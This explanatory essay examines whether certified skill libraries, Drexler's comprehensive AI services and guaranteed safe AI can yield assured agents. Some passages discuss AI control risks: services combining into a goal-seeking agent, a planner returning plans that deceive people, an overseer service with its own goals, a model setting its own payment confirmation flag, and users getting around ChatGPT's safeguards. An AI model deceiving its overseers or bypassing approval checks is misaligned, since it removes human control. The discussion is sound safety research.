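# Verified skill libraries as a route to assured general-purpose agents

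## What a verified skill is and how skills are combined

A verified skill library is a collection of small, reusable behaviours for an AI agent, each with evidence that it does what it should. An agent is a program that takes actions to carry out a task, usually with a language model or a learned controller making the decisions. Some researchers hope to build trustworthy general-purpose agents by proving each skill correct once and letting the agent combine skills freely for tasks that nobody planned for. This could save a lot of work, because small things are much easier to prove correct than large ones. But the people who rely on an agent care about what the whole agent does, and the proofs cover only the individual skills. The question is how much of the work of proof this approach removes, and how much remains or moves elsewhere, for example into the program that chooses the skills.

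### Three things people call a skill

In robotics and in reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good outcomes), a skill is a controller that runs for many steps, such as one that grasps a cup. Its usual mathematical form is the *option*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. An option consists of the set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks each movement, and a rule giving the probability that it stops in each state. The robot skills in *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) are options that each stop when the robot reaches a subgoal, such as the right pose for pouring, and the next skill then takes over.

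In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) points out that a skill may stop because it succeeded, because it ran out of time or because something went wrong. For example, a robot told to close its gripper may not be holding the book. Quartey therefore trains skills to output both movements and a running prediction of which conditions hold. A planner can use these predictions, which may be wrong, to decide what to do next.

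A skill can also be a script or tool, which is ordinary code that an agent calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a Python script that pulls every form field out of a PDF. The script gives the same result each time it runs on the same input.

In work on language-model agents, however, "skill" now usually means a folder. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, and the company made it an open standard two months later. The folder must contain a file with a name, a short description and instructions in plain prose, and may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent loads only names and descriptions at the start, and reads the full instructions when a task seems to match. Most of these folders contain only prose. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 601 skills in 158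 code repositories, and 514 of them had no scripts, reference documents or other extra resources.

This matters for proving anything about a skill, because a script has source code whose meaning is fixed by the programming language, while prose has no effect until a model reads it, and the model may read it wrongly. In *Skill-as-Pseudocode*, Li, Zang and colleagues (2026) watched agents play a text game about household chores. The agents read a skill, typed "put X in/on Y" where the game accepted only "move X to Y", and then read the same skill again. The folder format also has no mechanism to check that the instructions stay within the purpose stated in the description, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes.

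### An office agent with five skills

Suppose a small company has an agent with five skills for handling its invoices. The table gives each skill's *contract*, which consists of a precondition that must be true before the skill starts and a postcondition that is true when it ends.

| Skill | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ledger` | none | the agent has the ledger contents; nothing in the accounts changes |
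| `approve` | the invoice matches an order | the invoice counts as approved |
| `pay` | the invoice is approved and unpaid, and the balance is at least the amount due | the balance is lower by that amount and the invoice counts as paid |
| `archive` | the invoice is paid | the invoice is in the archive |
| `send_message` | the recipient is in the company's contact list | the recipient has the message |

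The ledger is the company's record of its accounts. The contact list includes suppliers as well as staff. Three rules bind the agent as a whole, whatever it happens to be doing:

1. The balance never goes below zero.
2. The agent never pays an invoice twice.
3. Ledger contents never leave the company.

The idea of a contract is older than agents. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) credits the name "design by contract" to Bertrand Meyer, who used it for software libraries. In its general form, set out in *Pacti* (2023), a contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component must meet whenever the assumption holds. For a skill that runs and stops, the assumption is a precondition and the guarantee is a postcondition.

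When a contract's assumption fails, the contract doesn't constrain what the skill does. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a state satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails in that state. So if the agent calls `pay` on an unapproved invoice, `pay` can do anything without breaking its contract. Some other part of the system must ensure that the invoice is approved, and proving that it does is called *discharging* the assumption.

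The table also relies on a convention about everything it leaves out. In the classical planning model that Quartey uses, each action has a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes, and the new state is

new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts.

For `approve`, the added fact is "this invoice is approved" and the deleted list is empty. Every other fact keeps its old value. `pay` also needs some arithmetic, because a balance is a number, but the same convention applies, so paying one invoice leaves the others unchanged. If the real `pay` also changed a supplier's bank details, for example, the contract would be false even though every change it lists happened as described.

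### Rules for the whole agent

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a skill or a system must or must not do. The first rule is easy to state precisely as balance ≥ 0 at every step. The third is much harder, because someone has to decide whether "ledger contents" includes a monthly total or a summary in the agent's own words.

A precise specification can also fail to capture what its writer wanted. Quartey gives the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the fridge. A natural way to write this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, is F(kitchen ∧ F fridge), where F means "at some point from now on". A robot that goes to the fridge, then the kitchen, then the fridge again also satisfies this formula. Only the person who gave the instruction can say whether the early visit to the fridge matters.

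An *invariant* is a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. "The balance is at least zero" is an invariant of the office agent if it holds on the first morning and no permitted step of any skill can make it false.

Invariants are the standard tool for proving *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. *Liveness properties* require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of both by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Any unfinished run, however, could still go on to satisfy a liveness property. The paper also proves that every property of these runs is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

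All three office rules are safety properties, so an agent that sits idle forever obeys them all. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property. It needs a different kind of proof, which shows that the agent keeps getting closer to the goal and must eventually reach it. The property can also be false, for example if the company never has enough money.

The distinction between safety and liveness also applies to single skills. "If `pay` finishes, the invoice is paid" is a safety property, which computer scientists call partial correctness. "`pay` finishes" is a liveness property. If only the first is proved, the skill may still hang forever.

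### Running skills together

*Sequential composition* means running skills one after another. To settle an invoice, the office agent runs `approve`, then `pay`, then `archive`. `approve` establishes one of the conditions that `pay` needs, and `pay` establishes the condition that `archive` needs. `pay` also needs money, which no skill in the chain supplies, so that part of its precondition must be met some other way.

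Combining skills is appealing because nobody has to write or check a separate procedure for each combination of objects and goals. In Quartey's main example, a robot brings a book from a table to a sofa by approaching the table, picking up the book, approaching the sofa and placing the book. When the request also includes a vase, the planner reuses the same descriptions of picking and placing with the new object.

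*Concurrent composition* means running skills at the same time, as when the agent pays two suppliers in parallel. The steps of the two payments can then interleave in many orders. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of skills running, a problem called state explosion.

The *orchestrator* is the program or model that selects the skills, orders them and fills in their arguments. In reinforcement learning it can be a higher-level policy. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (2013) defines a "policy over options" that picks, based on the current state, among the options that may start there. In a language-model agent the orchestrator is usually the model itself. It chooses based largely on the skill descriptions, which are limited to 1,024 characters each and which *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) calls the primary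 routing mechanism. If a manager asks the office agent to "settle Friday's invoices", the orchestrator decides which invoices those are, since the contract for `pay` does not cover that choice.

Any proof about such a sequence also depends on a model of the world. Quartey stresses that a plan which is "correct by construction" is correct only relative to its specification, its action model and the links between its symbols and the real things they stand for. Suppose an accountant pays an invoice by hand and forgets to record it. The agent's records still show the invoice as unpaid, so `pay` runs as its contract allows, and the agent pays the supplier a second time.

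### What "verified" can mean

A *certificate* is checkable evidence that a skill meets its specification under stated assumptions. Many skills labeled "verified" have no certificate, and the label covers a wide range of evidence.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes four levels for skill folders. Each skill carries a signed list of its *capabilities*, the kinds of effect it may have, such as reading files under a given path or sending data to a given host. The level determines when the runtime, the software that loads the skill and carries out its calls, must ask a person before taking an action it cannot undo.

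| Level | Evidence | When the runtime asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | none | before every irreversible action |
| Declared | an authorised signer has read the skill and attests that it stays within its listed capabilities | only for irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | the skill has also passed adversarial tests in which its observed effects matched the log of approved actions one to one | as for declared, but the runtime repeats the matching check during use and aborts if it fails |
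| Formal | a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its listed capabilities | as for tested |

Metere uses levels because, if the runtime asks people about everything, they soon approve everything without looking. But human checking drops most when a skill moves from unverified to declared, and that step depends on one signer's word.

The formal level was "aspirational" when Metere proposed it on May 18, 2026. Eight days later, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) described a way to reach it, using a bundle of evidence that the runtime can recheck without trusting whoever produced it. The proof covers only which kinds of effect a skill has, so a `pay` skill that sends the right kind of payment to the wrong supplier would still pass.

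NVIDIA uses "verified" differently. Its verified skills are cataloged, scanned, evaluated, signed and documented with a *skill card*. The scan looks for risky code and hidden instructions. The signature shows that the files have not changed since NVIDIA signed them, so a skill with a bug can still have a valid signature. The card records the skill's owner, purpose, known risks, output and version. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* asks skill authors for concrete risk statements, such as that a skill may overwrite reports in its output directory but must not write anywhere else. Such a statement comes close to a contract in plain English, but the card doesn't prove that the skill keeps to it.

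An earlier NVIDIA post defined "verified" without evaluation, which it called "the next layer". NVIDIA has since added evaluation, in which an agent attempts the same tasks with and without the skill. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication*, a skill passes if it meets the bar on every scored dimension with at least one supported agent. In August 2026 NVIDIA reported results for more than 300 skills. The average score for correct answers rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, while the security score rose from 97 to 98. These results are good evidence that the skills help, but weaker evidence about any single skill, since 85% of them had only one attempt per task and NVIDIA warns against reading the scores as probabilities of success.

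Other projects use weaker or more unusual tests. Li and colleagues call a contract "verified" once it passes four rule-based checks, which mostly measure how well its wording matches the original prose. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists libraries that admit a skill because another language model approves of it, or because it has proved useful so far. The *Scientific Agent Skills* developers (2026) are more candid. They review and try out the skills they write, but say this is not validation in the scientific domain.

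*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes another kind of check, in which the system tests a skill's preconditions and postconditions at each call so that later steps can depend on the result. For `pay`, the system would look up the balance and the invoice's status before the money moves and again afterwards. This can catch a failure in the current run, but it doesn't prove that the next run will be correct.

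Composing proofs requires a certificate that `pay` meets its whole row in the table every time its precondition holds, with the assumptions about the bank and the ledger written down. None of these labels guarantees all of this.

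## The case for building general agents from certified parts

Suppose the company had a certificate for each of the office agent's five skills. Five skills allow 125 different sequences of three calls and almost ten million sequences of ten calls, even without counting different invoices and recipients. Most of these sequences are useless, but some do jobs that nobody had in mind when writing the skills. If the certificates carried over to every sequence, five proofs would cover millions of them.

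Reuse also spreads the work of a proof over many runs. Proving `pay` correct might take an engineer a month (about 160 hours), which is too long for a script that runs once but comes to about a minute per invoice over 10,000 invoices. A proof also covers every input that meets the precondition, including those no tester would think to try, whereas a successful test of the whole agent on one job is weak evidence about the next. These benefits depend on certificates carrying over from skills to their combinations, which has been proved in one area of reinforcement learning.

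### Sixteen tasks from two

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early and unusually exact version of the reuse argument. Their agent acts in a fixed environment with a set of goal states, and each task specifies which goals are worth reaching. In the smallest experiment, a grid of four rooms, the agent learned one task of reaching either top room and another of reaching either left room. With no more training, it could then reach the room that is both top and left, the room that is neither, or either of the rooms that are top or left but not both.

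An ordinary value function could not support this, because it scores each state by the nearest goal and holds no information about goals further away. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use an extended value function Q(s, g, a), which scores action a in state s for an agent heading to goal g, with a heavy penalty for ending up at any other goal. The agent combines the scores for old tasks A and B with simple arithmetic:

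- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: (Q_all + Q_none) − Q_A

Here "all" is the task in which every goal is worth reaching, and "none" is the task in which no goal is. The agent takes the action with the highest combined score over all goals. This is provably the best possible behaviour for the new task if the scores for the old tasks are optimal. A guarantee that the old scores are optimal therefore also covers the new behaviour, which doesn't need to be checked separately.

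An agent that has learned K tasks can combine them to solve up to 2^(2^K) tasks, so 2 learned tasks give up to 16, 3 give 256 and 4 give 65,536. In a larger grid with 40 goals, a task can be any set of these goals, so there are 2^40 possible tasks, or about a trillion. The agent had to learn only 7 tasks in this grid, while an earlier method that could combine tasks only with "or" needed 40.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that all tasks share the same world, every action has one certain outcome, and tasks differ only in the rewards at the goals. The trillion tasks therefore differ only in which of 40 goals they reward. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that, under these assumptions, the best route to a goal is the same whether or not the current task rewards that goal. The agent can therefore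 rebuild the scores for every task from those for "all" and "none", however many goals there are.

Even this can fail when outcomes are random. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which each set of wanted goals may need its own best policy, so the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of goals. For example, a robot crossing an icy floor to one door may slide through the door next to it. How close it should pass to the second door depends on whether that door is also acceptable, so it can't plan its route for each door separately. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested random worlds, their combined policies were optimal or very close to it. That is encouraging, but it is experimental evidence, and composing proofs was meant to reduce the need for such evidence.

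The office agent is further still from these assumptions, because each payment changes the balance that the next payment depends on.

### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applied the idea of building from narrow parts to AI as a whole. Drexler started from the systems AI developers actually make, which perform particular tasks, whereas most writing about very capable AI at the time assumed a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself. He called these task-specific systems *services*. According to Rohin Shah's (2019) summary of the report, a service works on one task and has limits on its results, resources and time. A machine translation service, for example, could outdo every human translator, using extensive knowledge of history and science, and still do nothing but translate.

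Drexler argues that narrow services can add up to general ability because making a new service is itself a task. Developers today choose a problem, define a space of possible solutions, set an objective and run an optimiser. As services take over these steps, the collection can handle a request that no existing service covers, either by training a new service or by connecting old ones. The collection is then general, even if no single service is. It can supply agents as one kind of product, but Drexler denies that agents are a natural or necessary engine of progress.

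Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology is a precedent for this design. Richard Ngo (2019) points out in *Comments on CAIS* (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services) that Drexler had argued for nanotechnology as a precise form of manufacturing, without machines that copy themselves. In both cases the technology helps to improve itself, but no single machine improves itself.

Drexler claims several safety benefits. Strong optimisation for a bounded task tends to remove long-range scheming, which uses resources without helping finish the task. Services exchange information through defined channels, so people can see what passes between them even when each service is an opaque neural network. Developers can withhold information or resources from a service at its boundary, or supply an ability from outside so the service never has to develop it. They can make services compete with and criticise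 one another. If somebody builds a dangerous agent, other very capable services could help people detect and contain it.

These arguments are about structure, and Drexler does not prove that any particular service stays within its bounds, or that a collection of services that do so is safe. He writes in section headings that the approach can mitigate the problem of controlling advanced agents but does not solve it, and that avoiding agent-like behaviour in the collection needs further study.

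Drexler's bounds are guarantees without certificates, in the sense used for the office agent. Certified skills would supply the missing evidence, at least for services small enough to prove, and Drexler's account would explain how such small parts could do general work. Each idea is of limited use alone, because an assured general agent needs parts that stay narrow and that together can do general work. The guaranteed safe AI proposal adds a mathematical model of the world against which to check what the system does.

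### Contract-carrying skills in 2026

Skillware, an open framework described in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026), comes close to this combination. It replaces the folders of prose instructions given to language-model agents with packages of tested software. Each package contains a typed description of the inputs, ordinary Python code, directions for the model, reference data, and tests that run without any model. The model decides when to use a skill and fills in the inputs, and fixed code does the rest. For longer jobs, a fixed graph connects the outputs of one skill to the inputs of the next, so models don't have to agree on the next step in conversation.

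Peilivanidis tested 23 models under 368 conditions. Small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on local hardware, did better on complex multi-step jobs with the Skillware framework than the strongest models did without it. Skillware cut the text the models had to process by up to 84.8% and the cost by up to 97.3%, and it eliminated errors in the inputs.

This is good evidence for the economic half of the reuse argument, since somebody wrote and tested the code once and every model benefited. It is weaker evidence about assurance. The contract mainly describes valid inputs, so it can require that an amount be a number but need not state what `pay` leaves unchanged. The tests check examples, so such a skill would reach at most the tested level in Metere's scheme.

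The framework's safeguard for irreversible actions has a similar limit. A skill that transfers money will not run unless the call includes the flag `confirmed: true`, however persuasive the text that prompted the call. This stops careless payments, but the model fills in the inputs, so it can set the flag without anyone's approval unless the surrounding program controls it.

### Would one integrated agent do better?

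Drexler's critics mostly accept that collections of services can do a great deal. Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything. They disagree with Drexler about whether such collections can keep up with an integrated agent (one system trained as a whole) once somebody can build one.

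Ngo objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent. The office agent has the same problem. Its `pay` skill is simple enough to have a complete contract, but it leaves nearly all the work of running the accounts to the orchestrator. A `manage_accounts` skill would take over that work, but its contract would have to define good management.

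Ngo also doubts that many tasks divide cleanly. While writing his critique, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind, revised it, and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He cannot see how to split that job between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He allows that an advanced system may have modules, but he expects a design to lose out if people must be able to understand each module's role and its connections to the others. This part of the objection is the most damaging to certification, because somebody has to write down what a module does before anyone can prove that it does it.

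Shah, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained from raw input to final output overtook systems built in stages. He expects services to arrive first, because structured approaches need less computing power, but he expects single integrated systems to outperform them later at most tasks. Shah grants that structured systems cope better with situations unlike those they were trained on, which is a large concession to anyone who would accept lower average performance in return for assurance.

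Even if building general agents from separately certified parts is feasible, companies may not do it if copying a single general system is more profitable. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that copies of one artificial general intelligence could greatly reduce the cost of coordination and so take over much larger parts of the economy than companies own today. *AGIs as collectives* describes a strong incentive to copy a single general system many times and put the copies in contact, and distinguishes the resulting group from Drexler's interlinked services.

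Replying to Shah in emails that Shah later published with Drexler's permission, Drexler argued that integrated agents look simpler only because their workings are hidden. He thought that whatever mechanism lets such an agent combine its abilities should also work between services, which can share internal representations and train jointly on tasks they often perform together. He added that fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek have few direct links, so there is little to gain from training one system end to end on everything.

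Shah replied that closer integration makes services more opaque, so it is harder to reason about what each one does not know. That seems right, and it applies even more strongly to certificates. If two services train jointly, both change, and a proof about the old version of either does not carry over to the new one. Drexler may well be right that a collection of services can match an integrated agent, but that collection might no longer have parts that anyone could certify separately.

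### Can the collection become an agent?

In the comments under Shah's summary, Dai asked why somebody could not connect several services and end up with the kind of agent that Drexler wants to avoid. Shah answered with an example of two services, one that thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and another that takes a plan and carries out the next step. Each is bounded and neither pursues a long-term goal, but together they can do a wide range of things.

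Dai then imagined asking the planner for a way to cure cancer. Its time limit would not stop it from returning a plan that involves deceiving people who might object, or even human extinction. Shah conceded that the dangerous goals could be in the plan even if they were in neither service. He still thought the problem would be easier to fix in the plan, partly because people can inspect it, but admitted that he couldn't really say why.

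This exchange matters more for certified skills than the question of which kind of system performs best. Both services in the example could meet their contracts perfectly and still cause harm through the sequence of actions they produce together. Shah's version protects people by having somebody who can reject the plan read it first. Neither contract includes that step, and Dai had already imagined a hurried builder removing it.

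Ngo expects the trouble to be concentrated in an overseer service that assigns work to the others. He thinks the collection will need one because combining modules for new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world. He accepts that many services will be short-sighted and bounded by nature, but an overseer would have to plan and monitor complex projects over long periods, and if it had goals of its own it could use the modules to reach them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services as well, which again raises the question of whether such a decomposition can compete, now for the hardest job in the collection. In a language-model agent, the orchestrator does this job, usually without a certificate.

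Commercial pressure could also gradually turn a collection of narrow systems into an agent. Ngo describes a company where one AI system advises the chief executive and another carries out the advice, and the chief executive can no longer improve on either. The company then has no reason to keep the chief executive, and the narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and may pursue an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats people have described. But Drexler doubts that competition gives people much reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

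The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), expects pressure to build agents because services would be less effective. He also wonders whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether good thinking can be separated from agency, since people who think well keep choosing what to read next and whom to ask. Tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, raise a further doubt. Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge of the world and the ability to learn on the fly can still be a service. Perhaps it can, but "service" then includes systems for which nobody knows how to write a complete contract, let alone prove that the system meets it.

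### One general model, many skills

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after language models had transformed the field. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single kind of model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his picture still fitted reality quite well, because developers adapt general models to narrow roles with further training and prompts, and the models' general ability makes this easier.

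But he conceded several points. General agents seemed closer than he had thought, and he now expected people to build them. Language models also weakened his argument that a single agent must be more complicated than a collection of services, since one model can clearly have a wide range of abilities. And a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a harmful agent. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent is more valuable or safer than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones.

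The forecast partly matches the agents of late 2026. Developers share skills as small packages, and some libraries admit new skills once another model approves them, which is a rough form of the service that develops services. The forecast fits less well with the orchestrator, which is usually one general model that may also write new code when the library lacks a needed skill. Peilivanidis describes the prevailing design as a language model acting as planner, compiler, runtime and policy enforcer all at once.

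That design loses the benefits of keeping services apart. In Drexler's collection, a messaging service could see the ledger only if another service passed it along a channel that people could watch. In the office agent, the same model reads the ledger and writes the text for `send_message`, with no boundary between the two steps. Boundaries remain around skills that consist of fixed code with contracts, as in Skillware, and those are also the easiest skills to prove correct. Drexler hoped to spread general ability over many bounded services, but here it sits mostly in the model that calls the skills, and none of the five certificates would cover that model.

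## The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals for checking the decisions of a model like the one that calls the office agent's skills. The model can be an opaque neural network, but its plans take effect only after a separate program has established that their consequences are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Dalrymple credits Drexler with an earlier design of this sort, in which separate parts of a system specify a problem, solve it and check the solution.

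Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. The group would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

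### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the program that produces evidence that the system meets the specification within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They require the verifier to give a quantitative guarantee and the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where the model's builders are unsure, they should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

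Suppose the office agent proposes a plan for paying Friday's invoices. The strongest kind of certificate would be a proof that, for every world *w* the model allows,

P_w(the plan breaks a rule) ≤ p,

where p is an agreed limit such as one in a million, or zero. Some uncertainty goes into the probability. If the bank's server rejects one payment in a thousand, for example, the model can include that figure. Nobody can put a sensible figure on the accountant paying an invoice by hand (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), so the model allows both cases and the proof has to work in each.

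The certificate's guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the plan meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each would give if it worked.

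| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | no model (0), or a black-box simulator (1) | learned causal models that people test against known science (2) or audit in full (3) | a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world, so that no model is necessary (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | none (0), the impressions of human judges (1), or plain language that an AI interprets (2) | hand-written rules for a few properties (3), logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts (4), or AI-written rules with parts that people audit (5) | hand-written rules for safety in general (6), or everything people want in every context (7) |
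| Verifier (0–10) | nothing (0), or tests of increasing thoroughness (1–5) | searches that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | a search with known coverage after a finite time (8), a sound bound on the probability of failure (9), or such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

According to the guaranteed safe AI proposal, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Nobody has to read a level 9 proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and people can read that program instead.

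A guarantee can rank high on one scale and low on another. The office rule that the balance never goes below zero is easy to write by hand, which puts it at level 3 for specifications. The rule that ledger contents never leave the company would probably stay in English, at level 2. Even a level 9 proof of this second rule would show only that the agent obeys another AI's interpretation of the sentence. Metere's four levels for skill folders measure only the evidence, which corresponds to the verifier scale.

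### Proofs about effects

The example of the accountant who paid an invoice by hand shows how guaranteed safe AI differs from a certified library. With the library, `pay` met its contract, but the supplier was still paid twice. Under guaranteed safe AI, the verifier would reject any plan that sends the money without first checking the bank statement, provided that whoever wrote the world model had allowed for an accountant forgetting to record a payment.

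The same goes for Shah and Dai's planning service, which might return a plan that deceives people. A guaranteed safe system would check the plan itself, which is the source of the danger. But its specification would have to define deception, and its world model would have to include the people and their beliefs.

Sometimes a whole system is easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but a collision is easy to define. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work that specifies safety for a self-driving car as a whole, without a specification for its vision component. A certified library needs a specification for every skill, so it could not include the vision component.

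World models may also be simpler than the systems they are used to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. A verifier needs only the rules to check whether a grandmaster's move is legal. They admit that it is an empirical question whether this carries over to messier domains.

For pure software, the two approaches are nearly the same. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating a program from C into Rust. Its world model consists of conditions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, which is close to the assumptions in a skill's contract.

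The owner of a skill library reuses proofs about skills, though, whereas guaranteed safe AI reuses the world model and the specification, and each new AI system or plan needs its own proof against them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such proofs to take few resources to produce once the methods mature, which would make people less tempted to skip them.

### Where composition comes in

Nobody can write a single model of an electricity grid and everything that affects it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining approximate models as modules, much as scientists treat a fluid as a collection of molecules and each molecule as a collection of atoms. The main attempt to build this is a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under its original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), experts in different fields would be able to connect their models, so that a lockdown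 in an epidemic model, for example, would change the demand for power in a grid model.

An engineer can also split the claim that the whole system is safe into smaller claims about its components and prove each one. This is again difficult because components such as neural networks often have no specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe techniques that infer the parts, and the contracts between them, from the system itself. They also describe a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to start with sensors, memory and processors that have proofs grounded in physics, and to build larger systems whose verification includes verifying every part.

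In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann promises a modelling language and "a library of composability results". These results are theorems about when separate guarantees combine into a joint one. One theorem might give the conditions under which two controllers that are each stable alone stay stable when connected. Engineers would also need theorems like these to know which certificates in a skill library can be combined.

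### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the code, but not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk on Mars missions, so a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80%.

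Dickson thinks the systems that matter most are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested using their approach to screen DNA before a machine synthesises it, but according to Dickson, predicting precisely what a new virus would do means simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data to start from, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

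Dickson also expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. A buyer would need continuous inspections to be sure that the machine still matches the one described in the proof. A certificate for a physical system would therefore become less reliable over time, even if its mathematics stayed correct.

Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can still support a proof that nothing overheats. A proof can also put an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. Dickson had anticipated this second argument, and observed that proving a machine has only a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is far less interesting than guaranteeing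 that it never makes one.

For viruses, Ammann proposes asking whether any viral protein could get the virus into a human cell, which is a much smaller question than how ill the patient gets. Scientists could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of membrane. The test errs on the safe side, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It cleverly avoids simulating a body, but it also proves less. Dickson had mentioned that a sequence can do harm if somebody inserts it directly into a cell's DNA, and a test for cell entry would miss that.

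A commenter on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to think that useful approximations of this kind are feasible. Ammann's own example doesn't show whether they are. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat some human players. But, as Ammann says, that simplification has no certified limit on its error. She would add a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup when they diverge. The commenter was wrong to think that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong.

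Ammann is less concerned than Dickson about short guarantees. In one design, a capable controller runs the system, with a simpler, safer one as backup. The verifier only has to prove that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still take over and recover. Renewing that proof at every step can protect the system for as long as it runs. Stopping is enough of a backup for the office agent, but a car on a motorway needs one that can drive.

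Ammann thinks the approach suits non-chaotic domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what one individual will do. She expects generality to come from producing many narrow applications, which is also the hope for skill libraries.

Omohundro also replied to Dickson, saying that he and Tegmark wanted synthesis machines that provably refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approving body. They had never proposed to work out automatically which DNA is harmful. He argued that engineers should design systems so that their safety is provable, instead of looking for proofs about existing ones. Bridges stand for generations, he said, because engineers have rules for building them and know where those rules apply, and a computer could check designs against the same rules.

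This answers Dickson's demand for a simulated body, but someone must still decide which sequences to sign. That judgement becomes part of the *trusted base*, which is everything a guarantee depends on that nobody has proved. The bridge example has a similar gap, since rules written for honest engineers may not stop a designer looking for loopholes. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice would probably not hold up against very capable opponents.

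### Which objections also apply to a skill library?

Dickson's point about symbols applies to any skill whose contract refers to something outside the computer. The postcondition of `pay` is true only if the bank behaves as expected, and the guarantee for a robot's grasping skill depends on a model of cups and friction. The guarantee that `read_ledger` doesn't change the accounts is mostly about code, so only hardware faults and errors in the surrounding software could break it.

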